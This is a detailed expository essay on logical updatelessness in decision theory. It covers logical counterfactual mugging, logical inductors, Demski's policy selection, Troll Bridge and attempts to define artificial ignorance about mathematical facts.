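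A commenter asked why an agent should lose money just because the digit has a very short proof. Cousin_it replied that a mathematical fact may count as a coin only if it is harder to settle than simple facts about the agent. Nobody would have agreed in advance to a bet on whether 1 = 1, because everybody would have known the answer. This sets some limit on which facts an agent has to treat as unknown, though the limit depends on what the earlier agent could prove.

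Some participants preferred to bring back physical chance. Omega might toss a coin to decide whether to reward odd or even digits, or, as in Nesov's post, choose at random which digit to use. Paying then makes sense even if the digit is obvious, because the coin could have landed differently. But this is ordinary counterfactual mugging with some arithmetic added. It doesn't help if Omega was always going to use the millionth digit and reward the same parity.

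### Removing the simulation

A later version avoids both the edited program and the shorter-proof rule. Suppose that everyone at first has 10⁵ steps of computation, too few to learn anything about whether the 10¹⁰th digit of pi is odd or even, and later has 10¹⁰⁰ steps, enough to work it out. At the early time, Omega records *p*, its probability that you will pay $1 later if the digit is odd. Later, if the digit is even, Omega gives you $10 with probability *p*. If it is odd, you can choose whether to pay Omega $1.

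With even odds on the digit, someone whom Omega correctly expects to pay has an advance value of

0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50,

and someone whom Omega correctly expects to refuse has $0. Omega need not be a perfect predictor. If it gives payers a probability of *p*₁ and refusers a probability of *p*₀, being a payer is better whenever 5(*p*₁ − *p*₀) is greater than 0.5, that is, whenever the two probabilities differ by more than 0.1.

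Omega can predict your behaviour while it is as ignorant of the digit as you are, so it never has to simulate a world with the wrong digit. It could do this if it were a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns steadily improving probabilities to mathematical statements. You can't win both ways by calculating the digit and refusing to pay if it is odd, because that is the behaviour *p* measures. Once you know the digit, paying can't change *p*, so an agent that updates keeps its dollar, and its expected gain beforehand is zero.

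This seems to me the best version of the problem, because it shows that the case for paying doesn't depend on strange facts about impossible worlds. It also makes the early state of belief unusually clear, since one half is the best probability anyone can give with 10⁵ steps. An agent that keeps its actual early belief of one half therefore pays, and so does one that reconstructs what it should have believed.

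The card game in which Alice does best by never showing her card can be adapted in the same way. A comment under the 2020 post suggests dealing the card with a pseudorandom number generator that neither Alice nor Bob can predict. The card is then a mathematical fact, but Bob only has to reason about Alice's strategy, as poker players do.

The post describes a symmetrical game. Whichever parity the digit has, Omega asks you for $100, and it also gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had it told you the opposite parity. If you can't work out the digit yourself, always paying leaves you with $9,900 either way, and never paying leaves you with nothing. The post uses this to argue for paying in logical counterfactual mugging as well. That doesn't follow, as a commenter observed, because paying in the symmetrical game leaves you better off in the branch that actually happens,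 so you could pay there and still refuse to lose $100 for the sake of a logically impossible world.

### An agreement that nobody made

In cousin_it's story, the program writer really exists and is really ignorant. A week earlier, in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, Wei Dai (2012) had asked what happens if someone appeals to an agreement you never had the chance to make.

You wake up as an agent that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. Omega tells you that it calculated the millionth digit of pi and found it odd, so it made a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples and put you in charge. If the digit had been even, the universe could have produced either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples, and Omega would have put a staples maximiser in charge. You check the digit and confirm that it is odd.

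A staples maximiser now asks you to hand over control. It says that before you knew the digit, you would have wanted each of you to promise the universe to the other. That deal would have raised your expected number of paperclips from 5 × 10⁹ (a one-half chance of 10¹⁰) to 5 × 10¹⁹ (a one-half chance of 10²⁰). But if you now keep the promise you would have made, you get no paperclips.

Wei Dai wrote that if the staples maximiser is right, it seems we should honour any deal we would have made in ignorance of logical facts we now know. But then we have to decide how ignorant to imagine ourselves, since someone could equally ask what we would have agreed to before we knew that the first digit of pi was odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. If the staples maximiser is wrong, we have to explain whether it would also have been a mistake to make the deal *before* learning the digit, when it looked good.

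This is the clearest early appeal to a reconstructed self. An agent on the fixed-prior route can ask whether it ever held beliefs that favoured the trade. An agent that woke up unsure of the digit held such beliefs, at least until it checked. If an agent's maker had stored the first million digits in its memory, it never held them and can refuse. The staples maximiser's argument applies to both agents because it depends only on what they *would* have agreed to.

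Nesov suggested that agents in different branches can coordinate, even if they never shared a past, by each setting aside whatever the others don't know. They all work out the same joint strategy from what remains, and each then uses its own knowledge to find its part in that strategy. With a coin, you set aside only the result, but both maximisers can calculate the digit of pi, so it is common knowledge and you may use it. The staples maximiser has nothing to offer you in the only universe that exists, so you keep control.

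Wei Dai asked what such an agent would do if Omega explained the game before the agent could calculate the digit, and offered to turn it into one that would later hand over control. The agent would presumably accept, for a one-half chance of 10²⁰ paperclips. A theory that implies you should refuse the staples maximiser would then also imply that you should replace the theory.

Nesov came to share the worry. Learning the digit seemed to make the players worse off whichever way it turned out, because it destroyed their reason to cooperate. Perhaps the joint strategy should include four agents, the two maximisers in the actual universe and the two in the impossible one. If it does, you should disregard the digit and hand over control, because the four don't agree about the digit. The rule therefore gives opposite answers depending on whether impossible agents are included, and it doesn't specify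 whether to include them. After changing sides more than once, Nesov admitted to no longer knowing the right decision, and Wei Dai reported being in a similar state.

Wei Dai also had a practical case in mind. Two people who are building an AI together might disagree about its goals without knowing how powerful it will be or how efficiently it could serve each of them. They could fix a compromise now, or let the AI work one out later when it knows more. The staples maximiser's reasoning suggests that they could also bargain as if they knew even less than they do now.

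### The workshop's logical priors

In September 2013, researchers at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop in Berkeley tried to work out what a logical prior might be. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), cousin_it's account of ideas developed mostly with Paul Christiano, returns to the conflict between an AI that can't calculate the digit and the more capable program it has to write.

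The participants wanted an agent that would inherit its creators' uncertainty about the digit and pay in the mugging, but would still calculate the digit if someone offered it a simple bet. This required assigning probabilities to mathematical theories, including ones that were inconsistent but that the creators didn't yet know to be so.

The participants began with an earlier method for assigning probabilities to consistent theories. You start with no axioms and consider candidate axioms one at a time. If your theory proves or disproves a candidate, you move on. Otherwise you choose at random whether to add it or its negation. The participants tried relaxing the method so that a theory only had to avoid *short* proofs of a contradiction. But sometimes adding either a statement or its negation allows such a proof, so the method cannot continue.

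Next they gave each theory a quality between 0 and 1, based on how many consistency requirements it met. They took one statement to imply another, in the sense needed for counterpossibles, if adding the second to the first did not lower the best quality available. This definition fails because standard arithmetic, assuming it is consistent, can neither prove nor disprove its own consistency. Adding either answer creates no contradiction, so by this definition arithmetic implies both its own consistency and its own inconsistency.

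The attempt that worked uses randomly chosen proofs. Let A be the agent, B a program that it might run and *u* an amount of utility. The method draws a theory at random from the prior, then a valid proof within that theory, with shorter proofs more likely. The probability of *u*, given that A runs B, is the probability that the proof concludes "if A runs B, the utility is *u*", given that it assigns some utility to A's running B.

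Even an inconsistent theory can be useful under this definition. Suppose a theory consists of ordinary arithmetic plus a false statement about the billionth digit of pi. You can prove anything in it, but proofs that use the contradiction are long because they have to include a calculation of the real digit. A direct proof of what the agent would receive may be much shorter. If each extra symbol halved a proof's weight, a proof ten symbols shorter would count 1,024 times as much.

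Simple bets were still a problem. Suppose someone offers the agent $10,000 if the digit is odd, against a loss of $100 if it is even, with no prediction involved. An agent that gives the two parities equal weight would accept without calculating the digit and expect $4,950. It could expect $5,000 by calculating the digit and accepting only if it was odd. The participants borrowed a solution from Wei Dai's "UDT2", in which the agent chooses the next program to run instead of choosing an answer. The best program for the simple bet calculates the digit, while the best one for the mugging pays whatever the digit is. Cousin_it called the combination "UDT1.5".

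This is a version of the fixed-prior route, with a program as the policy. The method needs a suitable prior over theories, but the notes don't say how to find one. Four years later, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) kept the idea of deciding early how to use later calculations, but took the early beliefs from a logical inductor run only briefly.

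## 2016 to 2017: choosing a policy from an early state of belief

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defined logical inductors and constructed one. The construction provided a definite state of belief about mathematics at every stage of an agent's thinking, which the Berkeley workshop's notes had left open. An agent could now choose its policy at an early stage, while it still didn't know the digit of pi, but the early stages are also the least reliable.

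### Beliefs as market prices

A hypothetical market opens every day and lists a price between $0 and $1 for each mathematical sentence. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of one half. A theorem prover produces a growing list of results, and the aim is to price sentences sensibly long before the prover reaches them.

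A *trader* is a program that reads the prices so far and places orders at today's prices. Its running time on day *n* can grow only as a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, which limits how much it can work out. You value a trader's shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" that simple logic still allows, given the theorems published so far. The trader *exploits* the market if, under these valuations, its possible losses stay within a fixed limit over all days while its possible winnings grow without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no trader exploits.

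Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover publishes the theorem on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. From then on, the trader makes 50 cents a day forever. To prevent this, the market has to move its price toward $1 in the limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm lists all efficient traders and combines them into one, giving each a budget and giving those further down the list smaller weights. On day *n* it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain no more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true, so the total gain over all days is less than $1. Such prices always exist because the rules require traders' orders to change smoothly as prices change. Without that rule, no price would balance the market for a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, because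 a trader could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other.

Some trader can exploit any pattern that an efficient program can detect, so the prices come to reflect it. If distant digits of pi are as hard to predict as they seem, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches ten cents for large *n*, well before the prover can calculate the digit. An agent needs this kind of belief to see the point of paying in logical counterfactual mugging.

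However, these guarantees apply only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that you could set every price to zero on day 23 and still have a logical inductor, because one bad day gives traders only a finite profit. No program can compute how long you must wait before the price of each provable sentence is close to $1, because you could use such a program to decide which sentences are provable, and that is impossible.

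### A bit that the agent knows too well

The obvious way to make decisions with an inductor is to run it to stage *n* and take the action with the highest expected utility. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, found that an agent that does this may choose $5 over $10 every time, because a rich trader can bet that taking the $10 would yield nothing. The bet is cancelled whenever the agent doesn't take the $10, so the trader never loses. The usual remedy is *exploration*, in which the agent occasionally picks an action at random. But exploration shows only what happens when the agent acts unpredictably, which is misleading if the payoff depends on how others predict the agent will act.

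Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns updatelessness. An agent takes either 5 or 10. It knows a random bit *b*, which is 0 or 1, and a much more powerful predictor does not. Apart from a scaling factor, the agent's payoff is

*A* + 100 × *b* × *q*,

where *A* is the amount it takes and *q* is the predictor's probability that it would take 5 if the bit were 0.

When the bit is 0, the last term is zero and the agent does best to take 10. When the bit is 1, the agent can't change how it would have acted on a 0, so it takes 10 again. The predictor expects this, so *q* is close to zero and the agent gets about 10 either way. With a policy of taking 5 on a 0 and 10 on a 1, it would get 5 half the time and 110 the other half, an average of 57.5.

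Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret. If you refuse to answer certain questions even when you have nothing to hide, your refusal reveals nothing when you do have a secret. You may be worse off socially on the days when you could safely have answered.

Before it learns the bit, the agent would like to commit to taking 5 on a 0, so it would prefer a different decision theory from its own. An ordinary updateless agent avoids this by using its prior over the bit to choose its policy. That works if the agent's present beliefs are its prior conditioned on evidence, because the prior is still available. An inductor's beliefs don't have this form. Its prices on day *n* come from a new search that takes account of how each trader has done, and Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that its updating is not very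 transparent. Garrabrant concluded that nobody knew how to make an agent updateless about the results of its computations. Inductors that see no theorems had looked promising, but what they don't know is which axioms hold, which is different from not knowing what a computation will return.

### Deciding early how to use later beliefs

Abram Demski proposed a way round the missing prior, which was to use the prices of some early day in its place. The idea first appeared in *Predictable Exploration* (2017), which calls it a "hackish version of logical updatelessness", and *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* worked it out two months later. The agent faces a series of separate decision problems, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In problem *n*, it proceeds as follows:

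1. Run the inductor only to stage *m* = *f*(*n*), where *f*(*n*) is far smaller than *n*. One possible choice is *f*(*n*) = log *n*.
2. Take a finite list of policies. Each is a program that reads the beliefs of stage *n* and returns an action. Using the beliefs of stage *m*, find the policy with the highest expected utility.
3. Adopt that policy, except on rare exploration rounds, when the agent adopts one at random.
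4. Run the inductor on to stage *n*, give its beliefs to the adopted policy, and do what the policy prescribes.

Write P_n for the beliefs of stage *n*, E_m for an expectation under the beliefs of stage *m*, and *U*(*x*) for the payoff in problem *x*. The chosen policy is

π = argmax over policies *p* of E_m[*U*(*x*) | *f*(*x*) = *m*, and the policy in problem *x* is *p*],

and the action is π(P_n).

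The formula uses *x* instead of *n* because *n* may be too large for the market to have traded sentences about it by stage *m*. The agent therefore estimates how each policy does in a typical problem that shares the same early stage. If *f* is the base-two logarithm rounded down, stage 19 sets the policy for every problem from 524,288 to 1,048,575, including problem 1,000,000. The policy can still respond to the details of problem 1,000,000 because it takes the later stage's beliefs as input.

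The list of policies has to grow so that it eventually includes the best one, but it must not grow too fast. On a long list, errors in the estimates will make some poor policies look good, and a rule that picks the highest estimate will tend to pick them. A trader could then profit by betting against all the policies near the top. Such bets correct the estimates if the list grows slowly enough for traders to keep up.

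The agent also explores differently here, using a pseudorandom rule that no trader at stage *f*(*n*) can predict, which keeps the early estimates reliable. Anyone with more computing time can predict the rule, so the agent learns what happens when others can foresee its policy. It could not learn this from random choices between *actions*.

### Three cases the method handles

If each logical counterfactual mugging problem uses its own digit of pi, too hard to calculate by stage *f*(*n*), the two parities look equally likely at that stage, so the agent adopts a policy of paying. By stage *n* it knows that the digit has the losing parity, but it still pays. If Omega instead offers a simple bet on the digit, with no prediction involved, the best policy is to look the digit up in P_n and accept only if the bet wins. The workshop's participants had wanted an agent that could both pay in the mugging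 and use its later knowledge in the bet.

In a comment, Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the start and decide then to ignore the coin. Demski replied that an inductor's initial beliefs are too poor to recognise a mugging or work out what to do about it. Also, not all information divides neatly into what the agent should ignore and what it should use. Policy selection instead has the agent decide how it wants to respond to each thing it may come to believe.

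Gary Drescher's *Agent Simulates Predictor* problem shows how extra computing power can hurt an agent. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains $1 million if a predictor expects you to take only the opaque box. You have far more computing power than the predictor, so you can simulate it and find out what it predicted. Whatever the prediction was, taking both boxes then gets you $1,000 more than taking one. Even a weak predictor can foresee this reasoning, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

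Suppose the predictor runs an inductor to stage *g*(*n*), where *g*(*n*) is smaller than *n* but much larger than *f*(*n*). The predictor then has time to recompute the agent's choice of policy. At stage *f*(*n*) the agent can't yet simulate the predictor, but its market can have learned that the predictor's better-informed forecasts are reliable. The agent therefore expects about $1 million from a policy of taking one box and about $1,000 from a policy of taking both, so it adopts the one-box policy. By stage *n* it can calculate that the $1 million is there, but it still follows the policy and takes only one box.

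The best policy depends on how the predictor fills the box. If it puts in the million whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the agent can take both boxes slightly less than 5% of the time and average almost $1,000,050. If the amount it puts in is proportional to that probability, the agent does best by always taking one box.

Earlier versions of UDT that relied on formal proofs had more trouble with this case. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes a model by Vladimir Slepnev in which one party has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms. As Demski explains in a comment on *Predictable Exploration*, an agent with weaker axioms would have to stop thinking early enough for the predictor to prove what it will do, but late enough to have proved that the predictor makes no mistakes. There is probably no such moment. An inductor probably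 does have a suitable time to stop, because it can learn from a stronger system's record that the system is trustworthy without proving it.

In *XOR blackmail*, a predictor who knows whether a rare disaster has struck you may send a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if either the disaster has happened or you would pay on receiving it, but not both. If you wait for the letter before deciding, paying looks like good news because it would mean there was no disaster. But the disaster has the same probability, *d*, whatever your policy is. A policy of paying costs you (1 − *d*) × $1,000 on average and a policy of refusing costs nothing, so an agent using policy selection refuses.

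### A bridge that the agent won't cross

Demski's title says "most problems" because of cases like *Troll Bridge*. An agent gets 5 if it stays on its side of a river and 10 if it crosses a bridge. If it crosses while exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. The agent should adopt a policy of crossing and accept the risk of getting 0 on the rare occasions when it explores.

The agent might start with a prejudice against crossing and never lose it, because it would then cross only while exploring, and every attempt would end badly. But Demski's argument, which owes much to Sam Eisenstat, is that even an agent without this prejudice will come to avoid the bridge. Let S be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0", and suppose the theorem prover has proved S by stage *f*(*n*). If the inductor's beliefs are roughly consistent by then, the agent will adopt a policy of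 staying. If it still crosses, it must be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. So if S is provable, S is true.

The agent can follow this reasoning too. According to Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The agent therefore proves that crossing would get it 0, and from then on it crosses only while exploring. In nearly every round it gets 5 when it could have had 10.

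With logical counterfactual mugging, you can deal with easier digits by choosing a function *f* that grows more slowly. Each problem has its own digit, and if the digits get harder fast enough, stage *f*(*n*) is always too early to determine them. But here one line of reasoning covers all sufficiently large *n*. However slowly *f* grows, stage *f*(*n*) will eventually be late enough to contain the proof, and will contain it for every later problem too, so choosing a slower *f* only delays this.

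Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it. Christiano suggested considering a trader who began with 90% of the market's wealth and wanted the agent to cross. Demski answered that the proof would ruin this trader if prices jump to $1 as soon as the prover establishes a sentence. The argument might fail if prices move quickly towards $1 without jumping there. The problem is therefore serious for at least one natural kind of inductor, but Demski's sketch doesn't settle whether it affects others.

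### How early is early enough?

Policy selection clearly follows the fixed-prior route, with *f* setting the date of the prior. Choosing *f* therefore means choosing between crude early beliefs and later ones that may already include the digit. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* says that if you want the agent to pay in muggings with easier digits, "you have to accept crazier possibilities".

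The theory of logical inductors provides no rule for where to stop. Its guarantees apply in the limit, which any *f* that keeps growing will eventually approach, so the prices on day 23 could still be nonsense. If *f* is the rounded logarithm used above, the agent uses day 23's prices to set its policy for every problem from 8,388,608 to 16,777,215, so one bad day would spoil more than eight million decisions.

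In some cases no stage is early enough. Demski imagines someone who builds an agent to plant flowers and runs it only after checking that its code will make it plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it doesn't yet know at stage *f*(*n*) whether it exists, it will adopt a policy of planting. But its starting axioms may already describe the agent or include its sense data. It can then infer its own existence before choosing a policy, whatever *f* is.

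Demski called the method "a dirty trick" and offered no principle for choosing *f*. Different levels of processing power gave a series of descriptions of what would happen if the agent chose differently, and none was the single correct one. Some of the early descriptions seemed sensible, but Demski could not say why and thought a principled answer would be surprising.

Richard Ngo later suggested using the inductor's beliefs at a still earlier stage, *f*(*f*(*n*)), to decide how the agent should use stage *f*(*n*) to choose how it uses stage *n*. With the rounded logarithm, problem 1,000,000 would then depend on the beliefs at stage 4, since the base-two logarithm of 19 is a little over 4. This gives the agent more protection against learning something too soon, but it bases the first decision on the beliefs of an inductor that has learned almost nothing.

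Martín Soto replied that more layers can help in particular cases, but you still have to decide how fast *f* should grow. He also argued that the general problem has no solution. At any given stage, the agent has taken in too little information if it is too chaotic, and too much if it knows what it should ignore. To find the right point between these, you would already have to know which information you want. You could know this only by having thought about it at length, in which case you have already updated, or by having a lucky prior.

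The argument is persuasive against a rule for every agent in every environment, but it doesn't show that all choices of *f* are equally bad. In Agent Simulates Predictor, any stage will do if the agent has learned to trust the predictor but can't yet simulate it. Someone who knows which problems an agent is likely to face can aim for such a stage. Demski replied to Ngo that it would be better to respect human intuitions about what to ignore. An agent that ignores too much might hand control to beings that we don't think exist, much as Wei Dai's paperclip maximiser might hand its universe to the staples maximiser. If it ignores too little, it may miss the chance to cooperate with agents elsewhere.

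### Letting the agent decide how long to think

The workshop had borrowed from UDT 2, a more flexible arrangement that Wei Dai described on a private mailing list in January 2011. Wei Dai claimed in the original message that UDT 2 solved Agent Simulates Predictor, but was not very happy with the theory when reposting it in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski describes it as a version of UDT 1.1 in which the agent chooses among programs and decides as it goes how much time to spend looking for the best one.

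Christiano had asked what policy selection could do that UDT 2 couldn't. Demski knew of no problem that policy selection would get right and UDT 2 would get wrong. Policy selection's advantage was its precise definition, with *f* as an adjustable measure of how updateless the agent is. The two approaches are more similar than they look, because a policy-selection agent can adopt the policy of thinking for longer and then choosing.

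For this to work, the agent's early beliefs must at least reflect how poor they are. Suppose that the hurried agent in the first dice game, which plans to refuse, could recount for $1, and that it gives probability *r* to having made a mistake that hides a true value of $50. Recounting before it settles its policy is then worth

*r* × $50 − $1,

so it recounts only if *r* is above 2%. An agent that is wrong but 99% sure of its count will keep its bad policy, and the freedom to think for longer does it no good.

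Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's current beliefs come to match what it expects to believe later, and that it comes to trust those later beliefs. This is something like the required modesty, but this result too is about the long run, and the agent has to decide near the beginning whether to keep thinking. Demski wanted an early state of belief that already allowed for everything later computation might show, so that the best policy according to those beliefs would respond sensibly to each result. As of 2019, nobody had found one.

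### Keeping the chosen policy

Once the agent has chosen, Demski wrote, "the policy is locked-in". If a different policy of similar speed would do better, a clever policy may be able to consult the inductor about what that other policy would do, and then do the same. Demski thought one could probably use this to prove some kind of consistency over time. But the agent will copy better policies only if its early self happened to choose a policy that looks for improvements in a reasonable way. Demski would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use and still agree with its earlier self, but doubted that policy selection would ever yield one.

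The drawback is the same one the hurried agent faces in the dice game. Suppose a fluke in the early prices puts the probability of the losing parity at 99.5%. Paying in logical counterfactual mugging then appears to be worth −$49.50, so the agent adopts a policy of refusing. By stage *n* it has learned that the probability should have been 50%, but it can use this only if the policy it adopted at stage *f*(*n*) allows for such a correction.

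In a series of separate problems, the damage is limited because the agent's starting point moves forward as *f*(*n*) grows. But when Demski extends the method to a single problem with many decisions, the agent chooses one policy at the early stage and applies it to every observation that follows. It never chooses again, however long the problem lasts and however much it learns.

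## 2017 to 2018: the difficulty of simulating one's own ignorance

An agent that uses policy selection does not yet know the digit of pi when it chooses its policy, but it remains bound by any errors it made at that stage. The reconstruction route avoids those errors but requires *artificial ignorance*, a state of belief built to lack something the agent knows. In 2017 and 2018, several researchers tried to define such a state for cases where the agent knows a mathematical fact and the state must lack it.

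In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Garrabrant explains why ignoring a mathematical fact is harder than ignoring a coin flip. In the simple models where updateless choice is well defined, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start, so it never becomes more capable. It writes down a rule for responding to observations, which its later selves can follow without thinking. A real agent's later selves know more mathematics than the self that made the rule. The early self can't list a response to every theorem it might learn, so it has to hand control to a complicated program that it doesn't fully understand. Garrabrant compares this to a person trying to direct a more powerful AI.

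### Taking away a theorem

Suppose an agent's prior gives a weight of one quarter to each combination of a coin flip (heads or tails) and the weather (rain or sun). The agent learns that the coin landed tails and that it is raining. To ignore the coin but not the weather, it restores the case of heads and rain at its old weight. It can then compare policies across two cases of equal weight.

Standard probability theory never gives any weight to the negation of a theorem, so an agent trying to forget a theorem has no case to restore in which it is false. A bounded agent might instead keep a list of its beliefs and cross out "the 10,000th digit of pi is even". But the list still contains the definition of pi and the rules of arithmetic, so the agent can work out the digit again. To stay ignorant, it must also give up some of those rules or stop applying them at some point.

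The agent also has to suppose that the digit is odd and work out what follows. Soares and Fallenstein asked which laws of logic fail under such a supposition, and how their failure affects other statements. They weren't sure that these questions were meaningful.

The difficulty appears even with two digits. The 10,000th digit of pi is 8 and the next is 5, so one is even and the other odd. If the 10,000th digit had been odd, either the next digit would still be odd or the two would still differ in parity, but not both. With physical events, we use our knowledge of causes to choose. If you guess heads and the coin lands tails, we keep the coin's result fixed and say that a guess of tails would have been right, because your guess doesn't affect the coin. But digits of pi don't cause one another, and a table of probabilities for the two digits is consistent with either answer. Keeping the simpler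 statement fixed doesn't settle the question, because which one is simpler depends on which statements you take as basic.

### An inductor that never sees a theorem

*Universal Inductors* (Garrabrant, 2016) defines a *universal inductor* as a logical inductor whose theorem prover never outputs anything. The inductor assigns probabilities to infinite strings of 0s and 1s, and each place in a string can stand for a mathematical sentence, with 1 meaning "true". At every stage these probabilities form a proper distribution, which an ordinary inductor's need not do. To get beliefs about a particular theory, such as arithmetic or set theory, you condition this distribution on the theory's theorems.

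This seems to provide the prior that ordinary inductors lack, because you can get back to it by dropping the theorems. One attempt to build an updateless agent from this has two parts. The first produces a list of theorems. The second uses the unconditioned probabilities to choose a policy before it sees the list, where a policy assigns an action to every list that might appear. In effect this is UDT 1.1 with theorems in place of observations. In logical counterfactual mugging, the agent should consider both parities possible, and pay.

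The attempt fails because a powerful universal inductor can predict the digits of pi without any theorems about pi. A short program prints all the binary digits. A string that matches pi for a long way and then differs takes a longer program, which must also specify where the difference begins. As a rough guide, each extra bit of program halves a string's weight. If the difference begins at an arbitrary ten-digit position, specifying that position takes about 33 bits, so the false string gets roughly a ten-billionth of the weight of the true one. Given enough early digits, the inductor therefore assigns the correct later digits a probability close to 1.

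The mistake was to treat uncertainty about which theory holds as uncertainty about what a computation will output. A mathematician who doesn't know whether you are working in arithmetic or set theory can still calculate a digit of pi, and will get the same answer either way.

### Forgetting which problem you are in

Demski's *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) instead lets the agent keep its knowledge of the digit. Demski assumes that the agent has a trusted set of axioms, C, that correctly implies what it would have received if it had followed another strategy. Such a claim is a *logical counterfactual*, or counterpossible, because a different strategy would mean a different output from the same program. Demski doesn't say where C comes from. The question is whether an agent that had it could also become updateless about mathematics.

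C alone doesn't make the agent pay. If the digit is even, the agent concludes that handing over $100 would lose it $100, because supposing that it pays changes its action but not pi. Demski therefore considers a long series of muggings that use consecutive digits. The agent has a finite list of strategies and a tolerance ε. In each round, it uses C to calculate what every strategy on the list would have earned on average so far. It keeps its current strategy unless another has done better by more than ε, in which case it switches to the best one.

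Suppose the agent has been refusing, its tolerance is $10, and 48 of the first 100 digits were odd. Paying would have earned an average of

0.48 × $10,000 − 0.52 × $100 = $4,748,

and refusing has earned nothing, so the agent switches. In round 101 it pays if Omega asks, even if it knows the digit perfectly well.

Demski proves that the agent's long-run average comes within ε of the best available from any strategy on the list, if the averages converge and the effects of early mistakes eventually wash out. The tolerance ε prevents the agent from switching forever between equally good strategies. But if an early decision has permanent effects, the agent ignores them when it chooses, and the guarantee no longer applies.

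The method also needs a series of problems. If the series includes only the muggings in which the digit is even, paying loses $100 on average and the agent learns to refuse, although each request is the same as before. Demski observes that the series plays much the same role as the prior in UDT, because it determines which possibilities the agent prepares for. Demski suggests choosing the broader series when in doubt, but doesn't expect anyone to find a universal one.

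A commenter described the averaging as a way to introduce artificial logical uncertainty and wondered whether it was a case of "un-updating". Demski thought it wasn't. Un-updating means returning the inductor to a state of uncertainty about a particular fact, whereas here the agent uses its latest beliefs throughout and, in effect, pretends not to know which problem in the series it faces. This kind of artificial ignorance is attractive because every digit in the series is real, but it doesn't help with a single mugging that belongs to no obvious series.

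### Can anyone supply the counterfactual?

Jessica Taylor argued in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020) that nobody can give a full account of what C is supposed to provide, because reasoning about an inconsistent world eventually runs into the contradiction. Suppose a robot learns that its program is A, takes action X, and later simulates A and confirms that it outputs X. The claim that the robot could have done Y then requires a world in which A outputs Y, and no such world is consistent.

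Taylor prefers to say that a robot that did Y would have had a different program, B, and would have seen B when it looked, which makes the supposed world consistent. Demski objected that this world might be very strange. Suppose a robot has learned over many rounds that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. The most likely world in which its program makes it go right despite this experience may be one where going right usually pays $100. The robot would then go right for a reason unrelated to its actual situation.

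Demski raised another objection, which applies to artificial ignorance generally. An agent has to calculate to form beliefs about which programs produce which behaviour, so if it ignores everything it has learned by calculation, there is no reason to expect those beliefs to be any good. Taylor answered that the agent should ignore its observations but use its mathematics. This makes the proposal more workable, but the agent then has no reason to pay when the coin is a digit it has calculated.

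*Sketch Validity Criterion for Logical Counterfactuals* proposes a less demanding rule, under which an agent may suppose that a mathematical statement is true as long as it doesn't know the statement is false. This works for an early self that is weighing an odd digit against an even one. However, once the agent works out the digit, it can no longer validly suppose that the digit has the other parity, and an agent on the reconstruction route still needs to suppose this.

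### What else changes with a false digit

In 2018, universal inductors were the basis for a broader doubt about whether updatelessness towards mathematics is achievable. Let Omega use a distant binary digit of pi. If the digit has the winning value, Omega gives the agent $2, but only if the agent would have paid $1 on the losing value. An agent that gives the winning value a probability of *p* expects a policy of paying to be worth

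2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 dollars.

Suppose a universal inductor at the limit of its running time has seen many earlier digits and is almost certain of the distant one. If it gives the winning value a probability of 99%, paying is worth $1.97, so it adopts a policy of paying. If it gives the winning value 1%, paying is worth −$0.97, so it refuses. If half the digits win, it averages about $1 a game, compared with 50 cents for an agent that always pays. This is the old rule of calculating before you answer. It succeeds because the agent in Omega's simulation can tell that the digit it is shown is false and that paying there loses no real money.

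Nesov's Omega defeats this rule by changing the output of one subroutine, but an inductor's knowledge of pi is spread across a market of every efficient trader. Some traders calculate the digit by textbook methods and others by methods nobody has discovered yet. Some work on encrypted data, and some check their results and report an error if a bit has changed. Groups of traders can even store digits in the price of an obscure sentence for other traders to read. To make the whole market settle on a false digit, Omega would have to falsify all these calculations, then whatever else in mathematics depends on the same steps, and so on until it had changed everything.

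Some suppositions have no clear meaning. For example, if an agent chooses its policy with a standard method of factoring matrices, it makes no sense to ask what it would choose if matrices couldn't be factored.

Omega might falsify only the calculations it can easily find, leaving the simulated agent with a prior in which some calculations are wrong and others are right. If the agent knows in advance how Omega will do this, its best plan is to pay exactly when its beliefs show signs of tampering. The plan fails if Omega simulates the agent from before it adopted the plan. The simulated agent then already believes the false digit when it chooses what to do, so it may decide to refuse, in which case the real agent gets nothing.

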